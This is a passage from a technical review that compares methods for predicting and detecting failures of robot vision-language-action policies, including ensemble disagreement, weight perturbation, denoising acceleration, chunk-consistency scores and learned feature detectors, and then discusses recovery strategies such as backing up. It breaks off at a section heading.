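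The computer starts from random noise and generates a chunk with network 1. At each Euler step, it also computes the velocity that network 2 predicts at the same point. It squares the difference between the two velocities, multiplies the result by τ/(1 − τ), and averages over the steps. Then it repeats the calculation along a path generated by network 2, and averages over several draws of noise.

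The weight τ/(1 − τ) comes from a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of log(p₁/p₂) over actions drawn from p₁, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues prove that for two flow-matching models

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ τ/(1 − τ) · E‖v₁ − v₂‖² dτ

where the average E runs over the points that model 1 passes through at flow time τ. This matters because the epistemic term I(a; θ | o) from the first section equals the average KL divergence between each network's predictions and the pooled predictions of all of them. The average KL divergence between pairs of networks is at least as large. VFD therefore estimates an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty, as far as a few networks can represent it.

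Suppose each of the two networks outputs a single number, the gripper height, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the centres of the two curves are 0.1 apart, the KL divergence between them is 0.1²/(2s²).

| Spread of each network's actions, s | KL divergence | VFD with ten Euler steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

VFD gives the same gap between the two networks about twenty times as much weight when both are precise as when both allow a wide range of heights. If both networks give the same two grips equal probability, their velocities are the same everywhere and VFD is zero. Using more Euler steps brings the VFD estimate closer to its true value, whereas it shrinks LM-X's propagated variance towards zero. But VFD can't detect a mistake that both networks got from the policy they started from.

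Römer, Seeliger and colleagues first tested whether VFD, computed only from the first images, was higher for tasks that a policy failed more often. They used ten long LIBERO tasks and three policies. The rank correlation between VFD and failure rate was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, which also predicts future video. For action-chunk entropy, the correlations were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 respectively, so FastWAM's entropy tended to be higher for tasks it failed less often.

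They then used VFD as an alarm on Push-T, on LIBERO-Plus (which changes things like the camera angle, lighting and layout of LIBERO's scenes) and on a real robot with unfamiliar objects in the background. VFD averaged 72% balanced accuracy, compared with 64% for the best baseline, a detector of unfamiliar observations called logpZO.

VFD's advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO. Fewer false alarms fit the idea behind VFD, because two networks can agree on what to do in a scene that neither has seen. The false-alarm results and the balanced accuracies together imply that VFD flagged about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. On the real robot, one of the detectors of unfamiliar observations had a slightly higher TWA than VFD (0.61 against 0.58), although VFD was more accurate.

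VFD's cost depends on how many networks, flow times and noise draws it uses. On the real-robot rollouts, the trade-off looked like this.

| Networks | Flow times | Noise draws | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, fine-tuned separately | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two, fine-tuned separately | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two, fine-tuned separately | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
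| Two, fine-tuned separately | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One, plus a copy with noise added to its weights | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

The version that takes the least compute adds random noise to the weights of a single policy, with no second round of training. Surprisingly, it scored only two percentage points lower than the trained pair at the same settings.

### Five versions of one policy

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build a whole method on this idea, which they call perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). They change selected weight matrices W inside the policy to

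W′ = W + (σ/√n) ABᵀ

where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Changing every entry of a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns independently would take about 4.2 million random numbers. A and B together need about 260,000.

The original policy and four changed versions of it each generate a chunk from the same starting noise. PFD takes the variance of each number across the five chunks, averages these variances over the chunk, and then averages the last five results. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions. Each changed version keeps its weights for the whole rollout, so it behaves like one consistent alternative policy.

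Sharing the noise should remove most of the variance due to harmless choices, because all five versions will usually head for the same grip. But if the noise lies near the border between two grips, a tiny change in the weights could send one version to the other grip and produce a large variance. VFD is less exposed to this because it compares velocities at the same point, so the two paths never separate.

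Lee and Har tested PFD with π₀.₅ on 6,000 simulated rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, with objects moved, scenes changed or objects' appearance altered. On a real arm, they fine-tuned the policy to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup.

| Method | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real cup | Balanced accuracy, real cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.866 | 76% | 0.862 | 83% |
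| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 71% | 0.716 | 73% |
| Variance of resampled chunks | 0.814 | 71% | 0.803 | 80% |
| RND | 0.736 | 63% | 0.948 | 91% |

The comparison with resampling is the cleanest because both methods apply the same variance formula to five chunks, but resampling varies the noise instead of the model's weights. Varying the weights gave a higher AUROC in all twelve simulated groups of tasks, which is good evidence that uncertainty about the model predicts failure better than the variety in its actions. The advantage was less consistent at the alarm threshold, where resampling had the higher balanced accuracy in four of the twelve groups. Resampling also raised its alarms somewhat earlier on average.

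Entropy had a higher AUROC than PFD in six of the twelve groups, which is better than one would expect from its average. But its AUROC fell to 0.428, below chance, when objects swapped or changed places in the Object group.

Lee and Har describe PFD as training-free, but it still requires choosing σ, which they did using rollouts that included failures. In simulation, 0.6 worked best for π₀.₅ and 0.05 for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. On the real arm, the best value for π₀.₅ was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC dropped to 0.400, which is worse than chance. A value that works in simulation can therefore fail on a real robot. They chose the real-arm value using only ten failures, so the choice could easily have come out differently.

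### A straight path from noise to action

Denoising acceleration, from Rao and colleagues, measures how much the velocities that the policy computes change while it turns noise into an action chunk. It needs only these velocities, which the policy computes anyway.

To see why this could reveal uncertainty, let m be the average of the actions that could still result from the current point x at flow time τ. A perfect network's velocity is the remaining distance to that average divided by the remaining time:

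v = (m − x) / (1 − τ)

If only one action a* is possible, m equals a* throughout. The point starts at noise x₀ with velocity a* − x₀. After a tenth of the time, it has covered a tenth of the distance, so the remaining distance and the remaining time have shrunk by the same factor and the velocity stays the same. The point therefore moves in a straight line at constant speed.

If several actions are possible, m moves as the point gets closer to one of them, and the velocity has to change. Rao and colleagues add up these changes over the first p Euler steps and divide by the average speed:

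accel = p Σ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ / Σ‖vₜ‖

The table shows the velocities a perfect network would output with ten Euler steps. In the first case, the only possible action is 0.5. In the others, −0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, like the two grips in the earlier example.

| Flow time τ | One action, noise 0.1 | Two actions, noise 0.1 | Two actions, noise 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.09 | −0.95 |
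| 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 3.28 | 0.04 |
| **accel** | **0** | **6.7** | **1.9** |

With noise of 0.1, the point first drifts towards the midpoint between the two actions and then moves quickly to 0.5. With noise of 1.1, it is already on the right side and only slows down. The score differs by a factor of more than three for the same observation, so a single path gives a noisy estimate. The score also rises when there are two good grips.

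Real policies follow the pattern at least roughly. Rao and colleagues compared the score to the largest distance between resampled chunks in twelve combinations of models and tasks, and found rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.83. Leaving out the last few steps of the path usually raised the correlations.

The same geometry bears on what a learned variance can add. Rao and colleagues show that the spread of the possible actions can be calculated from J, the slope that LM-X already uses to propagate its variance. For one number, their identity implies

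Var(u | x) = ((1 − τ)/τ) × (J + 1/(1 − τ))

In the earlier four-step example, J was −1.96 at τ = 0.5. Adding 2 gives 0.04, the velocity variance in that row. So if a network has learned the velocities perfectly, its variance output repeats information already in its slopes. A separate variance output is more useful for an imperfect network, because it can also learn how large the network's errors are.

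To detect failures, Rao and colleagues used a running total that grows whenever the score exceeds its normal level plus a margin, and that never drops below zero. The total smooths out brief spikes in the score. They tested four policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, plus π₀.₅ on a real two-armed robot that sorts medical supplies. They used the same running-total method for all detectors and targeted false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

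| Detector | Average share of failures flagged | Lowest of nine settings | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 69% | 40% | 94% |
| SAFE, trained on labelled failures | 64% | 23% | 83% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 58% | 25% | 85% |
| FIPER | 57% | 25% | 81% |
| RND | 45% | 20% | 85% |

Denoising acceleration was the best detector, or tied for best, in only two of the nine settings. It had the highest average because it never did very badly. It also had an advantage because Rao and colleagues limited the other methods to keep them practical, for example to 32 resampled chunks per decision and 32 rollouts for training a detector. With more computation or data, some of the others might have matched it.

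Its alarms also give less warning than the reported figures suggest. In simulation, the median alarm came 18 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed rollout, depending on the setting, but failed rollouts usually end at the time limit, long after the mistake. In one recording, a pitcher slipped out of the gripper at around the 21st chunk, and the alarm came several chunks later. LM-X's warning time of 1.54 seconds is measured to the start of the failure, so the two figures can't be compared.

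Some failures did not bend the path, so the score missed them. One robot was supposed to turn off a stove burner but turned on a different one, and its score stayed low throughout. The policy had apparently misunderstood the instruction before it began generating the movement. Rao and colleagues found that the score also missed failures in tasks that need precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where a tiny error is enough to cause failure but barely changes the path.

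### Weight uncertainty carried through the Euler steps

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested seven estimators of uncertainty about the last layer's weights as failure detectors. Two were the versions of CoMP, their method that avoids the variance collapse. Every estimator scored the same recorded rollouts, so chance differences between rollouts can't explain differences in the estimators' results.

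The rollouts came from three robomimic tasks and nine LIBERO-90 tasks. On the robomimic tasks, the team shifted the starting positions of the gripper or the objects until the policies began to fail. On the LIBERO-90 tasks, π₀.₅ had to do things it had not been trained on, and it succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the estimators with the ordinary last layer, and their time per decision with π₀.₅.

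| Estimator | robomimic | LIBERO-90 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 65% | 63% | 0.91 s |
| GU (spread of finished chunks) | 74% | 77% | 0.94 s |
| VFD with sampled last layers | 77% | 76% | 1.80 s |
| CoMP-UKF | 77% | 78% | 1.85 s |
| VFD with two separately trained policies | 83% | not tested | not reported |

With the longer list of features from the last section, CoMP-UKF reached its best results on LIBERO-90, an accuracy of 0.794 and a TWA of 0.643. These figures and the average alarm time imply that it flagged roughly 64% of failures and 5% of successes.

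The gap between BayesDiff and CoMP suggests that the collapse harms alarms as well as error bars. Both use the same uncertainty about the weights, but CoMP was 12 to 15 percentage points more accurate. Part of this gap may come from their scores, since BayesDiff adds up the variances of the separate numbers while CoMP takes the variance of the chunk's total movement. Like BayesDiff, LM-X leaves out the correlations between steps and builds its score from separate variances. Changing both might not improve LM-X's alarm by the same amount, because its variance has a different source.

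Careful propagation seems to matter less than choosing good alternative networks. On robomimic, VFD with two separately trained policies was six points better than the best single-policy estimator. The single-policy estimators change only the last layer, so they can't capture uncertainty about how the earlier layers process the image. Training a second policy took less than an hour for the small robomimic policies, but it would be expensive for a model the size of LM-X.

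In the LIBERO-90 tests, π₀.₅ carried out five actions per decision at 20 actions per second, so each decision's actions took 0.25 seconds. CoMP-UKF's 1.85 seconds is also about seven times as long as that.

### First in one study, last in another

It's tempting to line up the headline results and pick the highest, but the studies measured different things.

| Method | Where the failures came from | Successes used for each threshold | Result |
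|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Ordinary rollouts and altered objects or positions | 50 (10 on real robots) | 78% balanced accuracy |
| VFD | Push-T, altered LIBERO scenes, unfamiliar background objects | 20 (10 on the real robot) | 72% balanced accuracy |
| PFD | Altered LIBERO scenes | 50 | 76% balanced accuracy |
| Denoising acceleration | LIBERO, unfamiliar kitchens, sorting supplies | 50 (8 on the real robot) | 69% of failures flagged, with a 10% false-alarm target |
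| CoMP | Tasks absent from the training data (LIBERO-90) | 20 | 79% balanced accuracy |

A difference of a few percentage points between rows means almost nothing. For detectors that appear in several studies, the results depend heavily on the setting. RND had the lowest average in Rao and colleagues' comparison but was clearly the best at predicting failures with the black cup. Lee and Har suggest that failures coincide with an unfamiliar appearance more often in a single, fairly constrained task. That seems plausible, and it would make RND a good choice for a robot with one job but a poor one for a robot that works in many kitchens.

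Versions of the same detector also differ. When Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested action-chunk entropy as a baseline, they set the box size to 3% of the range of the current samples. If all the samples were ten times as far apart, the boxes would be ten times as wide and the entropy would stay the same. They found that scaling the boxes this way worked better than using a fixed size, but it removes much of what the original score measured. Lee and Har computed entropy from five chunks, which limits it to 2.3 bits per step, compared with 8 bits for the 256 chunks that FIPER used for some tasks. Even so, entropy came close to PFD in Lee and Har's simulations.

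The running times are also hard to compare across studies. Two-network VFD added 32 to 89 milliseconds in one study. VFD with sampled last layers took 1.80 seconds in another, which used a different policy, different hardware and 16 sampled last layers instead of two networks.

None of the five studies tests a learned variance output as a detector. Rao and colleagues and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues both cite UA-Flow, the method most similar to LM-X's variance, but neither team ran it. Lou and colleagues ran none of the five studies' detectors on LM-X. The five studies also don't report the two measures Lou and colleagues used, which are how well the variance picks out bad commands and how many seconds the alarm precedes a marked failure.

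The evidence gives some reason to expect that disagreement between networks would help predict failure when added to LM-X's variance. In Lee and Har's matched comparison, changing the weights predicted failure better than changing the noise, and LM-X's variance includes the variety in demonstrations that changing the noise reveals. But LM-X's variance also includes the size of the network's typical errors, which resampling the noise does not measure, so the result may not apply to LM-X. Denoising acceleration would be the easiest alternative to try, since LM-X already computes every velocity this measure needs.

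## Can failures be predicted without estimating uncertainty?

Some detectors flag most robot failures in their tests without estimating uncertainty. They check whether successive action chunks agree, or whether the policy's internal features resemble those from earlier successes or failures. Several developers compared their detectors with the variance of sampled actions, which usually predicted failure less well, but none compared them with a learned variance like LM-X's. Each detector misses some kinds of failure, so a variance signal could still help if it catches those.

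### When a new plan contradicts the old one

A robot might predict a chunk of 16 actions and carry out eight before predicting a new chunk. It then has two predictions for each of the next eight moments, one from each chunk. The two should roughly agree if nothing unexpected happens, but they can also differ harmlessly, because the new chunk is generated from fresh random noise, which can lead to a different grip.

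Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, dealt with this by comparing distributions of chunks instead of single chunks. To compute their score, STAC, they sample 32 or 256 chunks at every replan, depending on the task, and measure how far the new samples, as a group, are from the old ones over the period both cover. They add up these distances from the start of the rollout and raise an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold, which they set from 50 successful rollouts per simulated task.

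One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are old samples, b and b′ are new ones, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose there are only two grips, a share p of the old samples goes to the side grip, and a share q of the new ones does. If k is 1 for the same grip and 0 for different grips, the formula reduces to

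D = 2(p − q)²

If the old and new samples both split evenly between approaching from the side and from above, D is zero, even though one sample from each set would disagree half the time. If all the old samples approach from the side and all the new ones from above, D is 2. STAC therefore responds to a change of plan but not to harmless variety that stays the same.

D can also miss wavering, because it would be zero at every replan if the robot kept sampling its grip from the same even split, as in Yang's obstacle task. In practice, the split will usually shift once the arm has moved toward one grip, so D probably wouldn't stay at zero for long.

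Of the methods Agia and colleagues tested on Push-T, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. The variance of the sampled actions did worse because it was often high in successful rollouts too.

### Erratic and stalled robots

STAC can't detect a failure in which the robot steadily puts an object in the wrong place or stops moving. Agia and colleagues therefore separate erratic failures, in which the robot's plans keep changing, from what they call task progression failures, in which the plans are consistent but don't complete the task. The second kind can be called "stalled" for short, although it includes robots that drift away or do the wrong thing.

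Sentinel, the full system, uses a vision-language model (VLM), a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, to catch stalled robots. The VLM receives a video of the rollout so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does. The VLM checked each rollout only twice, and when GPT-4o was the VLM, it took 14 seconds on average to respond. The team considers this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help.

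They report how many failures each part flagged and how many the two flagged together, which is enough to work out the overlap.

| Failures | STAC only | VLM only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic | 23% | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| Closing a box, mostly stalled | 8% | 31% | 57% | 4% |
| Covering a box with a blanket, mostly stalled | 3% | 76% | 9% | 12% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot (10 failures) | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

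The VLM barely helped detect erratic failures, and STAC barely helped in the blanket task, where the robot steadily put the blanket in the wrong place. Sentinel's false-alarm rate was between 10% and 14%.

Choosing the VLM was harder than it appears from the table, because the more reliable model differed by task. In the blanket task, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful rollouts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 16%. A majority vote over differently worded prompts reduced Claude's rate to 7%. In the box task, GPT-4o was reliable, but Claude raised false alarms in about two thirds of successful rollouts. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but someone would still have to test the VLM on each task.

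The variance of sampled actions flagged 26% of the failures in the first row, 25% in the second, none in the third and 60% in the fourth. Sentinel missed so few failures that adding this variance could have raised its detection rate by at most four percentage points in any row. This suggests that adding such a signal would help little, although results for resampled actions may not carry over to LM-X's variance.

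Sentinel detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that includes the method. Agia adds that the two categories of failure may not cover every case.

### Two numbers per chunk

Sampling many chunks is slow with a large VLA. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead computes two numbers using only the chunks that the policy already produces. The temporal consistency error (TCE) is the mean squared difference between the old and new chunks where they overlap. The action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the square root of the sum of the squared commands in the new chunk.

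Suppose each command moves the gripper a certain number of centimetres to the right. The policy predicts four commands and executes two. In the table, one arm slows down smoothly as it reaches the bread, and the other keeps changing direction.

| Replan | Smooth arm | TCE | ACM | Oscillating arm | TCE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | | 3.2 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.5 | −2, −2, −1, −1 | 9 | 3.2 |
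| 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 3.2 |

At the second replan, the smooth arm's old chunk still contains the commands 1 and 1, and its new chunk begins with 1 and 0.8. The differences are 0 and 0.2, so the TCE is (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02. The oscillating arm's old chunk also still contains 1 and 1, but its new chunk begins with −2 and −2. Both differences are 3, so the TCE is (9 + 9)/2 = 9.

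A stalled arm whose commands are all zero has a TCE of zero, even lower than the smooth arm's. Its ACM is also zero, which is suspicious only if the task should still be in progress.

TCE can also rise when the robot oscillates for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In the earlier example, a gripper controlled from images one step old oscillated even though the predicted variance was zero. If each chunk consists of one correcting movement followed by rest, two out of three new chunks differ from the previous plan by 10 mm. TCE would therefore detect this oscillation, which even a perfect variance output would miss.

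ActProbe feeds the two numbers, the elapsed time and the task description into a small network with about 24,000 parameters. The network keeps a running memory of the rollout and outputs a probability of failure. Training it requires about 50 labelled rollouts per task, including failures, and each use adds about 3 milliseconds.

Huang, Li and colleagues measured how well ActProbe's highest score in the first quarter of a rollout separates failures from successes. On tasks that the detector had not seen in training, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 in four combinations of policy and benchmark. A one-sample version of STAC, which uses the mismatch between chunks and needs no training, worked in three of these combinations. It averaged 0.68 in those three, compared with 0.74 for ActProbe, so most of the signal came from the mismatch.

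Rollout length may inflate these figures. If the first quarter means a quarter of each rollout's own length, it lasts longer in failures, and ActProbe could partly distinguish failures from successes by elapsed time, which is one of its inputs.

The detector also depends on a correct task description. On a group of coffee-making tasks, its AUROC was 0.82 with the correct description, 0.63 for a version trained without descriptions, and 0.40 with the description of an unrelated task.

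On a real humanoid robot, ActProbe classified only 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, about as many as random guessing would. One-sample STAC classified one correctly, and SAFE, described below, classified five. All three had been trained or calibrated in simulation with a different robot. A threshold set from a few successful rollouts on the real robot might have helped, but the team did not test this.

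### A detector for hidden features

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) recognise failures from the features that a VLA computes just before its last layer. When they plotted these features in two dimensions, those from failed rollouts of different tasks moved into the same region. In one rollout, this happened when the robot dropped a pot. They then trained a small network on the features from successful and failed rollouts. Each rollout is labelled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

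One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Another, SAFE-LSTM, also uses information carried forward from earlier moments. The table compares them with other detectors by AUROC over whole rollouts.

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of action tokens | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Least likely action token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Variance of ten sampled chunks | 0.71 | 0.71 |
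| STAC with ten samples | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| STAC with one sample | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Distance to stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Most rows are averages over four combinations of a VLA and a simulated benchmark. The token scores are available for only two of these combinations and the STAC scores for three, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

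Gu and colleagues found that token entropy predicted failures no better than chance on familiar tasks. Tang and colleagues got a similar result with average entropy on LIBERO-10, but using a sliding window raised their AUROC to 0.70. Token entropy therefore probably did poorly partly because of how Gu and colleagues combined it over time.

With π₀ on LIBERO-10, the variance of sampled chunks predicted failures on new tasks slightly better than SAFE did (0.75 against 0.73 for the better version of SAFE). Nearly all of this signal came from the gripper command, whose variance alone also reached 0.75, while the variance of the arm's movement was close to chance at 0.55. This fits the earlier explanation that hesitation is often about when to close the gripper. It also suggests that U_t, which averages many action dimensions, could dilute the most useful one. With π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that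 outputs tokens, however, the variance of the arm's movement was the better signal (0.80 against 0.74 for the gripper).

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision, whereas drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ 52% slower and π₀-FAST more than twice as slow. SAFE's main drawback is the data it needs. For the real-robot test, the team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. SAFE-MLP was the best detector in this test. In the two failures the team illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

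LM-X computes its log variance from features just before the last layer, the same kind that SAFE uses. A SAFE-style detector for LM-X could therefore learn to use much of the same information, and also learn which high variances are harmless. The variance output's advantage is that it needs no labelled failures.

### Two detectors without failure data

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine a check on features with a check on chunks, and use no failures to build either. Their last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD) measures how unusual the features are compared with those from the training data:

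(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. For a single feature with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 9 scores (4/2)² = 4. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same value would score 64. The method computes a score for every action in the chunk and keeps the highest. It always uses the same starting noise, so the score can change only if the observation does.

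Seligmann and colleagues point out that this distance is closely related to the Laplace approximation, which BayesDiff and CoMP use. LLMD is therefore close to an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though its developers present it as a detector of unusual features.

Their other detector, action chunk consistency (ACC), divides the mismatch between overlapping chunks by the range of the predicted movement. A 1 cm mismatch counts as 1 if the planned movement covers 1 cm, and as 0.1 if it covers 10 cm. This scaling makes sense because a small mismatch matters more during slow, precise work. ACC gives each new value a weight of only a tenth in the running score, so that it doesn't react to a single change of plan. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score takes seven chunks to pass 0.5.

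VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. It slowed the policies by only 1% to 2%, but it requires the data used to fine-tune the policy, and extracting the features took about an hour.

The team also proposes AUCPDT, a metric that combines precision, recall and detection time, where lower values are better. At a given threshold, each failure's detection time is the fraction of the episode that has passed at its first alarm, or 1 if there is no alarm. If three failures have first alarms at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a fourth is missed, the average is 0.55. AUCPDT is the area under the curve of this average plotted against precision, as the threshold changes and precision rises from the overall failure rate to 1.

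The metric penalizes missed failures, which Lou and colleagues' average lead time does not necessarily do. It doesn't need labels for when each failure began, but without them it can't show whether an alarm came before the failure. Results are also hard to compare across tasks, because a detector that never raises a useful alarm scores 1 minus the failure rate, which is 0.5 if half the rollouts fail but 0.1 if nine in ten do.

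The table gives averages over six real tasks with π₀.₅ and over four sets of altered LIBERO tasks with X-VLA, a smaller model.

| Detector | Real tasks: AUPRC | Real tasks: AUCPDT | Simulation: AUPRC | Simulation: AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| STAC | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| ACC | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| LLMD | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
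| VLA-FAIL (ACC or LLMD) | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

In simulation with X-VLA, the combination worked as intended. ACC was accurate but slow, LLMD was faster but less accurate, and together they had the best AUCPDT. On the real tasks with π₀.₅, ACC alone was more accurate than the combination and detected failures just as early. In simulation with π₀.₅, action-chunk entropy had the best AUCPDT, 0.43, compared with 0.47 for VLA-FAIL. STAC's results depended even more on the setting. It was almost perfect with X-VLA in simulation, but its AUPRC was only 0.18 with the same model on a real drawer task.

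### What is left for a variance signal

A new signal is worth adding if it catches failures that the others miss, even if its own accuracy is modest. Huang, Li and colleagues compared which failures each detector caught when π₀.₅ performed simulated kitchen tasks. ActProbe caught most of the failures that SAFE and a detector of unfamiliar observations caught, as well as others that both missed. In that setting, adding either one to ActProbe would have caught few additional failures.

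According to Seligmann and colleagues, the ACC part of VLA-FAIL works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, while the LLMD part is better when the robot retries an action endlessly or falls back on a stock movement that doesn't fit the scene. But LLMD could add little at a practical threshold. On a real task with blocks, ACC alone flagged 47% of X-VLA's failures, LLMD alone flagged 7%, and together they flagged 52%. The team set these thresholds using only 20 successful rollouts, so a single unusual rollout could have made LLMD's threshold far too high.

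None of these comparisons includes a learned variance, so we can only infer what it would probably add from the kinds of failure. When a robot behaves erratically, variance would often be redundant, because a mismatch between chunks already shows that the plan is changing. It might give an earlier warning, though, because it can rise in the first uncertain chunk, whereas a mismatch needs two chunks and ACC's smoothing adds several more.

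A learned variance would probably help little with stalled robots, because it can be lowest during the longest waits. It may also stay low if the policy has misunderstood the instruction. VLA-FAIL can also miss both stalls and misunderstood instructions. LM-X's progress output seems better suited to these failures because Lou and colleagues trained it on failed rollouts and it doesn't require a slow call to a VLM.

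A learned variance would be most useful for failures that happen quickly while the robot's predicted actions remain consistent. Suppose the robot pushes a part toward a slot in a familiar scene, its action chunks all agree, and the tip misses by a millimetre. ACC and LLMD would both be low, and a VLM that takes 14 seconds to respond would be too late. The variance could still be high if the network had learned that its errors are large at this point. LM-X's variance ranked errors best on the part-insertion task, although it also triggered a warning during an insertion with no reported failure.

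## What can a robot do when the warning comes?

A robot that gets a warning can back up, replan sooner, ask a person, think longer or refuse to start. Its owners can also use the warnings to decide which demonstrations to record next. Most of these responses raised success in at least one experiment, and refusing to start prevented many failed attempts. But the gains over simple alternatives were often small, and some responses did harm when the robot used them too often. The main systems below rely on signals other than a learned variance. Lou and colleagues leave responses to LM-X's signals for future work, so nobody knows how well its variance would work as a trigger.

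### Backing up

In *Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021), Hung, Sun and colleagues had a simulated arm return to a position where its policy had been less uncertain. At each step, they ran the last layers of the policy 50 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the commands differed. Commands get smaller as the gripper slows near an object, which also shrinks their variance, so they scored the size and direction of each command separately.

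If the sum of the last 20 scores (0.8 seconds) passed a threshold, the arm moved back to the position where uncertainty had been lowest in the previous 20 steps. The system then sampled several commands and chose the one that a second network predicted would lead to the least uncertainty.

To set the threshold, the team assumed that a robot that backs up succeeds as often as the average robot. Suppose the average success rate is 60%, and 20 test runs lie above some threshold, of which five succeeded. Backing up in all 20 should then produce 12 successes, a gain of seven. The best threshold is the one with the largest expected gain.

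The table gives success rates over 100 scenes per task, for the larger of two networks.

| Method | Pushing a cube | Picking and placing a cube | Picking up a stick and touching a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Policy with random parts switched off, no recovery | 53% | 69% | 79% |
| The same, moving randomly when uncertain | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| The same, moving to a random starting position | 58% | 76% | 83% |
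| The same, returning to low uncertainty | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The headline gains of 12, 22 and 15 percentage points are the differences between the first row and the last. Compared with random movement, the gains are only 2, 8 and 3 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 scenes. Much of the benefit seems to come from changing the network and from moving the arm at all.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested a simpler retreat with three VLAs. A small detector similar to SAFE estimates the probability of failure. When the estimate passes a threshold, the arm moves back along its recent path and the robot tries again with the unchanged policy. If the arm backs up past the point where it grasped the bread, the gripper reopens.

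On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π₀-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π₀.₅. The time limit was the same with or without retreating, and time spent retreating counted towards it. The method can't put a knocked-over object back, and Landeg and Tambe tested it only in simulation.

π₀.₅'s success rate fell to 92.8% when a lower alarm threshold made it retreat more readily, for 50 to 150 steps at a time. With the same threshold but retreats of exactly 50 steps, the rate rose to 95.6%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much of the available time.

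They also give a rule for when retreating pays off. If a share F of runs fail and a share S succeed, rescuing a fraction c of the failures and ruining a fraction b of the successes changes the success rate by

cF − bS

On the long tasks, retreats that rescue one in five of SmolVLA's failures raise its overall success rate as long as they ruin fewer than about one in eight of its successes. But π₀.₅ succeeded in 99.2% of runs on LIBERO's object tasks, so ruining 1% of its successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would gain.

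### Executing only the reliable part of a chunk

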